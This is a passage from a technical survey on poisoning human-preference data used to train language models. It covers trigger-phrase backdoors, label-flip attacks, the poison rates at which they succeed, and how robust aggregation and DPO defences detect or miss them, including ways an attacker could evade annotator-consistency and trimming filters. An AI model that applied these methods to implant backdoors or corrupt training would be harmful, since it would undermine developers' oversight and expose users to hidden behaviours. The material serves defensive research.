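A high local poison rate doesn't guarantee success either. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured a response with a negative stance toward AI. After DPO, two models preferred the attacker's response in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, but the attack succeeded on only 30% of held-out tests for one and 7% for the other. This may be because DPO trains relative preferences, so a response can go from much less likely than the alternative to much more likely while both remain improbable.

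### Close preferences and single votes

RankPoison, the attack that made answers longer, doesn't fit the denominator explanation well. Almost every pair of responses differs in length, so nearly the whole dataset is relevant to the attack's target. Flipping 5% of labels therefore can't have raised the local poison rate far above 5% by count, although the rate was higher by weight because the attacker chose pairs with large differences in length.

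The attack worked because honest preferences about length were already close, so the attacker only had to remove a mild preference for short answers.

An attacker has to flip fewer votes when honest annotators are closer to an even split, as with a consensus ranking of two items. The identifiability thresholds don't depend on this split because they assume the vote probabilities are known exactly. With unlimited votes on each pair, a robust method can recognise a small distortion of the true probability as corruption, but a single vote for the less popular item could just as well be an honest minority opinion.

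This explanation follows from the arithmetic, but the attacks in this section don't test it, because none of the researchers varied the number of votes per pair. Wu and colleagues recommend collecting many responses to each query and taking the majority. They point out that 70 annotators supplied the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in their safety dataset, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. If five randomly chosen annotators judged each pair, those four would form a majority on only about 0.07% of pairs (own calculation). A dishonest minority could still decide the result when the honest annotators disagree, so the real protection would be weaker.

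### How much does the training method matter?

The thresholds describe what the best possible method could recover, but developers fit reward models by maximum likelihood, which weights false labels the same as honest ones. The choice of method clearly matters when estimating lists of scores, because any rate of corruption can make Rank Centrality fail, while more robust methods can tolerate some.

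The evidence for reward models is thinner. Fu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same kind of poisoned data with five preference-learning algorithms, and found that switching between common algorithms helped only a little. The trigger lowered answer quality by an average of 30% with DPO, 29% with rDPO (a version of DPO designed for noisy labels), and 23% with IPO, the most resistant algorithm.

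Wu and colleagues found a larger difference between model types. On the Amazon reviews, an attacker needed to flip 10% of labels to fully control a linear reward model, but only 5% for a neural network. The network fitted every training label on clean data, while the linear model fitted 92%. A model that can fit every label may also learn false ones more easily, though the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

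None of these methods comes close to the best possible estimator, which would have to search for the parameters that exactly match the largest number of labels. The results are consistent with the idea that maximum likelihood makes attacks easier, but they can't show how much a better method would narrow the gap between the poison rates at which attacks succeed and the proven thresholds.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

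If most of a dataset is irrelevant to the target, adding more irrelevant data shouldn't dilute an attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

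The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many clean refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which had little to do with the behaviour under attack. This limits what the result means for preference data, because the experiment shows that irrelevant data doesn't dilute poison but not whether many more clean refusals would.

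Whether the share or the number of false comparisons matters should depend on how much honest data bears on the target. Suppose an attacker adds 100 false comparisons about a feature that also differs in 1% of honest comparisons (own example). With 10,000 honest comparisons, the local poison rate (the share of false comparisons among those that bear on the target) is 50%. With 100,000, it is 9%, so the share matters. If the attacker instead uses a trigger that no honest prompt contains, the local poison rate is 100% in both cases, and the number of false comparisons matters more.

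*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a theorem that appears to contradict the constant number. If the loss is smooth and the clean data constrain the parameters in every direction, a small poison share ε moves the parameters in proportion to ε. But the movement also depends on the inverse of the loss's curvature. In a direction that only a share s of clean comparisons inform, the curvature is proportional to s, so the parameters move in proportion to ε/s, the ratio of poison to relevant clean data (own derivation). For a new trigger, s is zero, so the clean data don't constrain every direction and the theorem doesn't apply.

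The same theorem helps explain why poisoned models look normal in ordinary tests. Under the theorem, the loss on clean data rises only in proportion to ε², so a poison rate of 1% contributes a factor of one in 10,000. This doesn't exactly match the paper's own pretraining runs, where the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε.

A few hundred poisoned examples aren't always enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the data, failed to implant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked on about 1% of prompts, even when a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it worked on 20% to 24%. There was only one training run at each rate, but the results suggest that teaching a model complicated behaviour takes more poison than teaching it to output gibberish.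 In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), mixing in clean data weakened a fine-tuning attack, provided the defender had enough trusted data.

Whether attacks on preference data depend on the share of poisoned comparisons or on their number is still an open question. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of poisoned preferences hadn't investigated how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate of a fixed dataset, so the share and the number rose together. A proper test would keep the number of false comparisons fixed and add honest ones, some relevant to the target and some not.

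### Poison at more than one stage

An attack can also succeed at a low poison rate in the preference data because another stage of training was poisoned too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. They could poison the examples the model first learned to imitate, the preference data, or both.

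With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an attacker who poisoned only DPO's preference data had to poison 2% of it to reach 100% success. If the attacker had already poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in the imitation data, poisoning 1% or less of the preference data was enough for nearly 100% success. That 0.5% was about 22 of the 4,500 refusals, or 0.09% of the full imitation set.

In the two-stage recipe with a separate reward model, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect on the language model, and clean preference training removed the behaviour that poisoned imitation data had taught. Poisoning both stages succeeded. However, Rando and Tramèr succeeded by poisoning about 5% of preference data alone, on larger and older models, so the minimum rate differs between experiments even for similar goals.

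### One change or a whole policy

Attackers who want to control the model's entire policy need much more poison. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the trained model's response probabilities are close to those of a complete target policy. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, the number of added comparisons that is enough for DPO is proportional to |g·(θ† − θ₀)|, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target parameters θ†, and θ₀ are the starting parameters. When honest comparisons consistently oppose the target, this number grows with the size of the dataset, as it does for linear rewards.

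The proven thresholds are compatible with attacks that succeed at a 0.3% poison rate (own derivation). Suppose θ moves from the parameters that best fit the clean data, where the gradient is zero, in a direction that changes the predictions for only m comparisons. The other comparisons add nothing to the gradient at the new point, so the attacker has to overcome only those m, apart from any penalty on large weights. The number of poisoned comparisons needed still grows linearly, but with m instead of the size of the dataset.

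In the example with 320 honest votes for a feature and 80 against, an attacker who can only add comparisons needs 240 to bring the feature's weight to zero. The number is the same whether the dataset has 10,000 comparisons or a million, as long as only 400 of them involve the feature. If honest comparisons about the feature grow with the dataset, the number the attacker needs grows too.

Measured attacks fit this account. In most of them, held-out accuracy hardly changes, so the model still orders most responses correctly. The theorems concern recovering all the scores, and by that standard such an attack has mostly failed.

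A developer can't rely on a general percentage to determine how many flipped labels are enough to change even one decision. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove that finding the smallest number of flips that changes a classifier's decision on one test point is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. They calculate lower and upper bounds instead.

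### The rates and their denominators

In the table, "maximum likelihood" means ordinary training of a separate reward model. The first three rows are theoretical results, and the rest are measurements.

| Rate | Share of what | Attacker's aim | Estimator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Each item's edges in a random graph | Hide the true scores | Best possible, with unlimited votes | Threshold (Agarwal and colleagues) |
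| 50% | Voters, assigned to pairs at random | Hide the true scores | Best possible | Threshold (Datar and colleagues) |
| Just over ε/2 | All labelled examples | Errors on a share ε of cases | Fewest training errors | Attack can succeed (*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*) |
| 0.3% | All pairs, chosen near the target | Promote or demote one response | Maximum likelihood | 100% success (Wu and colleagues) |
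| 0.5% | All pairs, chosen by safety features | Lower the safety score | Maximum likelihood | 92.3 to 83.1 (Shi and colleagues) |
| 1% | Size of the original dataset, as added pairs | Mention a named target | Maximum likelihood, plus poisoned imitation data | Positive mentions on at least 95% of prompts for four of six targets (Baumgärtner and colleagues) |
| 5% | All pairs | Longer answers | Maximum likelihood, then reinforcement learning | Answers 36% longer (RankPoison) |
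| 5% | All pairs | Harmful answers after a trigger | Maximum likelihood, then reinforcement learning | Success for Rando and Tramèr, failure for Sanderson and colleagues |
| 2% | All pairs | Harmful answers after a trigger | DPO | 100% success (Sanderson and colleagues) |
| 3% | All pairs | Mention a named target after a trigger | DPO | Increase of 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model (Fu and colleagues) |
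| 10% | All pairs | Negative stance toward AI | DPO | 7% and 30% success (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) |

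## Do filters built for rank aggregation still detect corruption?

Filters built for rank aggregation mostly fail to detect corruption in the data developers usually have. The filters that approach the thresholds for rank aggregation rely on contradictions, either among comparisons of the same items or among voters who judged the same items. A dataset with one ranking per prompt contains almost no such contradictions, even when many of its rankings are false. Collecting several labels per prompt restores some of the missing redundancy, and shared features are another source of it.

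### Multiplying ratios around a cycle

The filter of Agarwal and colleagues relies on the fact that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds around any cycle of comparisons multiply to 1 in clean data. For example, if items A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the odds of winning are 2 for A against B, 2 for B against C, and ¼ for C against A. If an attacker changes the first odds to ½, the product falls to ¼. At least one of the three odds must then be false, but the product doesn't show which one.

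Overlapping cycles help locate a false edge. In a complete graph of 50 items with one false edge, that edge belongs to 48 triangles with a wrong product, while each honest edge belongs to at most one of them. The algorithm gives every edge a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and minimizes the total. The scores around each short inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, and the scores at each item must stay within the assumed corruption rate. The algorithm then deletes the edges with the highest scores and fits strengths to the rest.

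The proof covers corruption of less than 1/125 of an item's edges, so it doesn't cover even one false edge at an item with fewer than 125 neighbours. A response in a ranking of nine has eight neighbours. The filter also has to tolerate products that differ from 1 by chance. For a triangle among four items whose strengths differ by at most a factor of two, the tolerated range is finite only if each pair has about 312 or more votes (own calculation).

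The filter worked well beyond its guarantee in simulations, so these numbers alone don't rule it out. The greater obstacle is that a ranking can't contain a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. With one ranking, each pair has a single vote, so its odds are infinite or zero. Suppose we replace them with odds of 3 to 1 for the winner (own example). For the ranking a, b, c, multiplying the odds around the triangle gives 3 × 3 × ⅓ = 3. The reversed ranking gives ⅓, but so does going around the first triangle the other way. Only a cycle would give 27 or 1/27, so every triangle in every ranking, honest or false, gives 3 or ⅓.

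*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which describes a dataset of preferences between long answers, calls a triple "not testable" if one answer beats both of the others, because the remaining comparison can't complete a cycle. Any three responses in a ranking form such a triple. Looking for longer cycles doesn't help either, because no comparisons connect one prompt to another.

The filter gets slightly more evidence if the attacker edits single pairs after rank breaking. In a ranking of four, three of the six possible flips swap neighbours and leave another valid ranking. Two others create one cycle of three pairs, and the filter can't tell which of the three is false. Only a flip between the top and bottom responses exposes the false pair, because it creates two such cycles and the false pair is the only pair they share (own calculation).

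### Cycles in honest data

When several people judge the same responses, cycles can appear without any corruption. Three people with different preferences are enough to produce one (*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, 2025). Suppose three honest annotators submit the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The product of the odds around the cycle is 8, so a strict cycle filter would delete at least one honest edge.

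Many developers now use AI labels, which also contain cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports that GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds more cycles than random noise around a single ranking could explain, for every combination of model and dataset tested. In one moral dilemma, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

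Removing cyclic data can still improve a dataset. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a graph-based filter for the data used to train AI judges. Training on the filtered data reduced but did not eliminate cycles in the judges' preferences, and it brought their judgments closer to those of humans. But such a filter could improve ordinary data and still accept a false ranking with no cycles.

### Comparing voters with each other

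Byzantine Spectral Ranking, the method of Datar and colleagues, looks for suspicious voters instead of suspicious edges. For each item, L randomly chosen voters compare it with all d of its neighbours. The algorithm tries every way of attaching plus and minus signs to the d answers, adds up each voter's signed answers, and finds the median total. A voter is suspicious if their total is more than

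5√(½ · d · log L)

from the median. If enough voters are suspicious for the same choice of signs, the algorithm discards their votes on that item. It then runs Rank Centrality on what remains. Trying all the signs exposes voters who coordinate on only some of the pairs, and a faster version does this for small groups of neighbours at a time.

A k-way label fits this design well, because one ranking compares each response with all the others. The difficulty is the number of voters. The guarantee requires

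L ≥ 18d / ε²

votes per pair, where d is the largest number of neighbours and the dishonest share of voters is at most (1 − ε)/2. So ε is twice the margin below one half. In a ranking of k responses, d is k − 1, which gives these minimums (own calculation):

| Dishonest share to withstand | Votes per pair, k = 4 | Votes per pair, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | 225 |
| 25% | 216 | 576 |
| 40% | 1,350 | 3,600 |

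Preference datasets have far fewer annotators per sample. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports using up to five and keeping the three who agreed most. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar procedure with three to five. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that 189 annotators labelled an average of 225 examples each in MultiPref, another public dataset, which is about four labels for each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons and includes 2,582 sets of responses that were each labelled by at least ten people.

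Much greater overlap is possible with a small set of prompts. For the same paper, 15,000 people in five countries each saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose their favourite of four responses to each, giving about 5,000 choices per prompt. But the algorithm also needs each person's order for the other three responses, which these choices don't include. Datar and colleagues tested their method on complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and note that most datasets don't record who cast each vote.

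On lists of up to nine responses, the method as analysed would never remove a voter, even with thousands of voters, so its output would be the same as Rank Centrality's (own calculation). A voter's total can differ from the median by at most d, the number of neighbours a response has. This is below the threshold for removal unless d is at least 12.5 log L, where L is the number of voters. The minimum is nine neighbours with two voters and 68 with 216 voters, but a response on a list of nine has at most eight.

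In most of their simulations, Datar and colleagues used a lower threshold of 1 + √d, which flags more voters and equals 2.73 for a list of four. With five annotators, this would remove the vote of someone who ranked last a response that the median annotator ranked first, whether that person was an attacker or an honest annotator with unusual taste.

### Separating a simple pattern from sparse errors

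*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies a related idea directly to language-model data. It treats the n responses to one prompt as the items of a list and arranges the preference probabilities for all pairs in an n-by-n matrix. Under the Bradley–Terry model, taking log-odds turns the entry for i and j into uᵢ − uⱼ. The resulting matrix has rank 2, so every column is a combination of the same two columns. False entries usually raise the rank. Robust principal component analysis splits the matrix into a low-rank part, from which the method computes the ranking, and a part with few nonzero entries, which should contain the corruption.

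The proof allows at most

n / (1024μ²)

corrupted pairs per response. Here μ is at least 1, and is larger when a few responses dominate the pattern. Tolerating one corrupted pair per response therefore takes at least 1,024 responses to the same prompt, or about 2,048 if their scores are evenly spaced (own calculation). The paper's own formula for μ gives at least √(n/2), and with that value the bound stays below one pair for any n.

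The method did much better than this in experiments. Nguyen and colleagues collected 15 responses to one prompt, a request for a blog post about Hawaii, and used GPT-4 Turbo to rank them. When they randomly corrupted 10% of the 105 pairs, the method recovered the original matrix. It tolerated 40% after they added 15 imaginary responses assumed to be worse than all the real ones. However, the corruption was random, and the uncorrupted entries were exact probabilities with no voting noise.

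A larger test used 80 prompts with up to 34 responses each. The attacker added five dismissive responses per prompt, such as a refusal to waste time on the question, and manipulated the comparisons to move them up the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version of the data and measured how often its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length:

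| Training data | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 170 |
| Recovered | 10.84% | 1,718 |

This is evidence that the method can undo a crude attack when every response to a prompt has been compared with every other. The original probabilities came from GPT-4 ratings, one per response, so they fitted the rank-2 pattern perfectly before the attack. Nguyen and colleagues used ratings because they found no public dataset in which several judges compared the responses to each prompt.

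A single human ranking doesn't fit the pattern. If each win again counts as odds of 3 to 1, the log-odds matrix always has rank 2 for three responses and rank 4 for four (own derivation). Nguyen and colleagues treat a high matrix rank as a sign of tampering, so their test would pass every ranking of three responses and fail every ranking of four, whether honest or false.

Pooling the prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the version of the method that handles missing comparisons needs on the order of n log n pairs, drawn at random from all possible pairs. Most of those pairs would compare responses to different prompts, and the usual datasets have no such comparisons.

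### Softening every ranking equally

CoarsenRank needs neither repeated votes nor the identities of voters. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification*, assume that the Plackett–Luce model is only approximately right, for instance because users differ in accuracy or don't share a single true ranking. Instead of modelling each kind of error, they raise the probability of every ranking to the power

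τ = α / (α + N),

where N is the number of rankings and α expresses how closely the data should follow the model. As α grows, τ approaches 1 and the method becomes an ordinary Plackett–Luce fit.

The exponent is the same for every ranking. With α = 1,000 and 33,000 rankings, the data count as about 971 rankings, but if 1% of the rankings are false, they still carry 1% of the weight (own calculation). Softening makes the prior assumptions about the scores more influential relative to the data. If the prior is flat, the best-fitting scores don't change. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a stronger penalty on large network weights, which limits how far any ranking can move the scores, whether it is false or honest.

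The theory covers data distributions close to some Plackett–Luce model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pan and colleagues note that the Wasserstein distance works better with adversarial outliers and unseen data. They chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is easier to compute with and because rank aggregation doesn't have to generalise to new items, but the second reason doesn't apply to reward models.

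CoarsenRank consistently outperformed the alternatives on four real datasets, though these datasets contained no deliberately planted false rankings. Two of the alternatives, which estimated how reliable each user was, did well on the dataset where each user had supplied at least 60 rankings. They improved little on the other three, where many users had supplied only a few.

### Overlapping annotators

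Unlike responses, annotators recur across prompts. Developers can therefore combine evidence about an annotator from hundreds of pairs, even if each pair has only a few labels, as long as other annotators labelled the same pairs.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a table for each annotator, giving the probability that they report A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, B or a tie. The algorithm starts with provisional true preferences, estimates the tables from them, uses the tables to update the preferences, and repeats until the results settle. It then drops likely ties and gives more weight in DPO training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

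This could even make use of some dishonest labels (own observation). If an annotator reversed every preference and most annotators were honest, the table would show the reversal, and their vote for A would count as evidence for B.

On MultiPref, the method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Simply dropping the pairs annotators felt least confident about raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, so estimating reliability may account for only part of the gain. Huang and colleagues didn't plant any dishonest annotators. The lowest reliability estimates mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, which suggests that an attacker could hide by spreading false labels over many accounts.

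An attacker who lies about only one subject is even harder to find. Suppose two honest annotators agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate among InstructGPT's labelers (own calculation). Someone who reverses every label agrees with an honest annotator on only 27%, and 20 shared pairs are usually enough to expose them. If they reverse only the labels on one subject, and it makes up 2% of pairs, they still agree on 72.1%. Distinguishing that from 73% takes about 9,300 shared pairs, roughly 40 times as many as the average MultiPref annotator labelled.

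So many are needed mainly because annotators honestly disagree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites several datasets in which more than 20% of preference labels were noisy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that the usual quality checks compare annotators' answers with a correct answer, which preference data often don't have.

Keeping only the labels that agree most can also help attackers who work together. In a hypothetical example, three honest annotators rate a pair −1, 2 and 3, where positive numbers favour B, and two attackers both enter −1. The average of all five ratings slightly favours B. A rule that keeps the three ratings closest to each other, like the one in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, keeps the three −1s, so the annotators appear to prefer A unanimously.

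Consistency filters have drawbacks even when no one is attacking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their own method might treat minority groups as adversaries, and suggest reviewing the entries it changes.

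### Comparisons across prompts

Developers could also connect the separate groups of responses by asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, if scores are normally distributed, these pairs differ more in quality, on average, than pairs from the same prompt. Honest annotators should then make fewer mistakes on them.

The cut condition sets a minimum useful number of these pairs (own derivation). One link between two prompts puts their scores on a common scale but completes no cycle. A second link completes a cycle, which can reveal an error but not which link is wrong. With three links and exact preference probabilities, the two uncorrupted links agree, which identifies a false one. For every prompt to withstand one false link, 33,000 prompts need at least 49,500 links, compared with the 198,000 pairs that rankings of four already imply. Real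 links would also need repeated votes, since a single vote doesn't reveal the preference probability.

### Cycles in feature space

For a linear reward, comparisons that share no responses can still be checked against each other, because the effects of features on the log-odds add up (own derivation). Suppose a detailed answer beats a plain one with odds of 2 to 1 on one prompt, and an answer with sources beats one without them with odds of 3 to 1 on another. On a third prompt, a detailed answer with sources should then beat a plain answer without them with odds of 6 to 1. If the recorded odds are far from 6 to 1, at least one of the three labels is wrong.

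These three comparisons work like a cycle, although they come from three unconnected prompts. In general, N comparisons whose differences span d features provide N − d independent checks of this kind. With 100,000 single pairs on separate prompts and 4,096 features, there are 95,904 checks, even though the comparison graph has no cycles. But one vote isn't enough to estimate the odds of a comparison, so a practical test has to pool many comparisons with similar features.

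*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a data pipeline that does something similar for reward models by looking for contradictory labels among similar prompts and responses. It combines human annotators, language models and retrieval of related examples. The combination agreed with human judgment 93% of the time on objective tasks and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. These figures show that the pipeline reduces ordinary labelling errors, but they don't measure its resistance to an attacker.

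Comparing each example's label with those of similar examples should work best against false labels scattered among honest ones. If an attacker uses a trigger phrase that no honest prompt contains, the most similar examples are the attacker's own, and their labels all agree.

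## What do defences built for learned rewards guarantee?

Some defences guarantee recovery from random errors at a known rate, but they can make a targeted attack worse. Others limit the damage from errors that an attacker chooses. Those limits are useful only when honest data cover every direction in feature space well, and most of the proofs assume that scores are linear in fixed features.

### Correcting for random flips

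Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips independently with the same known probability ε. If L(w, l) is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L(l, w) the loss for the opposite label, they train on

[(1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the clean label. For a flip rate ε, the correction turns a recorded vote share q into (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If 80% of honest annotators prefer a response and 10% of labels flip, the recorded share is 74%, and the correction restores 80% (own calculation).

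The correction makes the estimates noisier, so developers need about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data to reach the same accuracy as with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

The same correction works for a separate reward model. In a test on film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipped 40% of the labels at random. A language model trained with the corrected reward model earned an average reward of 0.94, compared with 0.78 without the correction and 0.99 with clean labels.

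An attacker chooses which labels to flip, so the flip rate for the whole dataset is a poor measure of the attack. In the earlier example, honest annotators preferred a feature 320 to 80, and flipping 0.12% of the dataset made the count even. Correcting for that rate still leaves the count even (own calculation).

Assuming a higher flip rate doesn't help either. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the corrected loss gives flipped pairs a larger gradient in the wrong direction. For a linear reward, one flip shifts the gradient by z/(1 − 2ε) instead of z, while the curvature stays the same (own derivation). At an assumed rate of ε = 0.3, each flip has 2.5 times its usual effect.

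Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compared random label flips with a targeted attack. They flipped 30% of 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and gave the corrected loss the true flip rate. They then measured how far each trained policy diverged from one trained on clean labels, where zero means identical response probabilities. The correction cut the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010 under random flips but raised it from 0.289 to 1.079 under the targeted attack.

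Chowdhury and colleagues also give a version of their correction for k-way labels. It assumes that a ranking is correct with probability 1 − ε and otherwise equally likely to be any other order, so a full reversal is as likely as a swap of two neighbours. Honest mistakes probably don't follow this pattern, and an attacker's rankings need not. However, the correction amplifies a false ranking less than a false pair. For lists of four and ε = 0.3, the amplification factor is 1.46, compared with 2.5 for pairs (own derivation).

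### Discarding the comparisons that fit worst

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that corruption is random. Its attacker inspects the dataset and can change up to a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way, including the response features as well as the labels.

The defence first rescales the features using a covariance estimate that is robust to outliers, then filters the rescaled features, because the attacker may have planted extreme values. Next, it fits a reward model, discards the fraction ε of comparisons to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, refits on the rest, and repeats until the likelihood hardly improves. A reinforcement-learning method that also tolerates corruption then trains the policy.

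The guarantee limits how much true reward the policy loses compared with the best possible policy. It depends on a coverage constant ξ. If feature vectors have length at most 1, every direction v of length 1 must satisfy

vᵀSv ≥ ξ,

where S is the covariance matrix of the feature differences. The loss of reward is then roughly proportional to ε/ξ, provided that ξ is at least 5ε.

That last condition is restrictive. Suppose the rarest feature differs by 1 in a share s of the comparisons and is unrelated to the others. Then ξ can't exceed s, so the theorem applies only if the attacker changes at most s/5 of the dataset (own derivation), which is a fifth as many comparisons as inform that feature. With exact preference probabilities, the identifiability threshold for that feature was one half.

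Having more features makes the condition even stricter. Feature differences have a squared length of at most 4, so with 4,096 features, the average squared component along at least one direction is at most 4/4,096. The theorem then covers corruption of at most 0.02%, or about 20 comparisons in 100,000 (own calculation).

Mandal and colleagues also prove results under weaker coverage. Their method keeps every reward function that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, and trains the policy against the least favourable of these. The data then only need to cover the directions that matter for the policy the developers hope to match. But the bound on lost reward shrinks only as ε^(1/4) for small ε, so cutting the corruption to a sixteenth halves the bound. With a different coverage condition and a more elaborate algorithm, the bound shrinks as √ε. Both bounds also grow with the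 number of features.

All these guarantees concern average reward over the usual prompts, so a policy can meet them and still contain a backdoor (own observation). If only the attacker types the secret trigger phrase, a policy that responds to it loses almost no average reward.

Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in a simulated grid world and describe fine-tuning language models as future work. Wu and colleagues considered a similar rule in 2024, but no defence they ran on language-model data had much effect.

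### Discarding the longest comparisons

Yang and colleagues score each pair by the length of the gradient shift that flipping its label would cause, instead of looking for corrupted pairs. For a log-linear policy, this shift, βz, doesn't depend on the parameters, so a defender can calculate its length before training. The length is the same for both labels, so an attacker who flips labels can't alter the score.

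Their first method, Trim-K, drops the K pairs with the longest feature differences, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps them with reduced weight. The pair at rank r gets the weight

e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) for r ≤ K,

and all later pairs get a weight of 1. In the main experiment, with K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the longest pair had a weight of 0.09 and the pair halfway down the list 0.30 (own calculation).

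Take β = 1 and let δ be the length of the longest pair that Trim-K keeps. For any attack with at most K flips, the gradient after trimming differs from the clean gradient on the full data by at most

clean bias + Kδ/(N − K).

The clean bias is the error from discarding honest information, which would occur even without an attack. Yang and colleagues show that it is at most Kδ plus the total length of the dropped pairs, all divided by N. The other term bounds the effect of the flips that remain.

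Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have length 2, the rest have length 0.5, and K = 100 (own example). Without a defence, the attacker can shift the gradient by at most 200/1,000 = 0.2. Trimming lowers the attacker's part to 50/900, or 0.056, but the clean bias may be as high as 0.25. If the long pairs express the same preferences as the others on average, the actual clean bias is close to zero and trimming helps a lot, but a defender can't verify this without clean labels. The bound calculated from lengths alone is never lower than the bound for ordinary DPO, because it includes the total length of the dropped pairs divided by N (own derivation).

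To turn this into a limit on the parameters, Yang and colleagues divide by the curvature of the loss in its weakest direction. Rare features are a problem here too, because they make that curvature small. If only 20 of 100,000 comparisons differ in a feature, each by 1, and all 20 remain after trimming, the curvature in that feature's direction is at most 0.00005. With K = 20 and δ = 1, the guarantee then allows an error of about 4 in the feature's weight (own calculation), enough to turn an 88% preference into a 12% preference.

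The table shows the divergence from the clean policy in the experiment with 30% of labels flipped. The penalty discourages parameters from moving away from their starting values:

| Training method | Random flips | Longest pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
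| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining 0.018 is all clean bias, since Trim-K gave the same figure on clean data with the same K.

The targeted attack chose flips that would cancel the gradient at a policy on the opposite side of the starting point from the clean policy. Only 42% of its flips were among the longest 30% of pairs. Trimming the longest 30% removed those flips, along with nearly 28,000 honest pairs, so the flipped share of the data fell only from 30% to 25% (own calculation). The resulting policy was further from the clean policy than it was with no defence.

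The penalty provided most of the protection against the targeted attack, reducing the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K brought it to 0.118, and adding Soft-Trim-K brought it to 0.123. Length carries some information, because dropping the longest pairs worked better under this attack than dropping the same number at random. With random flips or clean data, random dropping worked better.

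Two existing methods, designed for distribution shift, had even lower divergences of 0.103 and 0.107 under the targeted attack, but their divergences were already 0.096 and 0.089 on clean data. A method that ignored the labels would also have a similar divergence under every attack, so a steady divergence doesn't necessarily mean that a method has learned well. Divergence also doesn't directly measure the quality of the responses.

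Yang and colleagues' bound covers an attacker who knows about the trimming and flips only pairs just below the cutoff, but they didn't test how much damage such an attacker would do.
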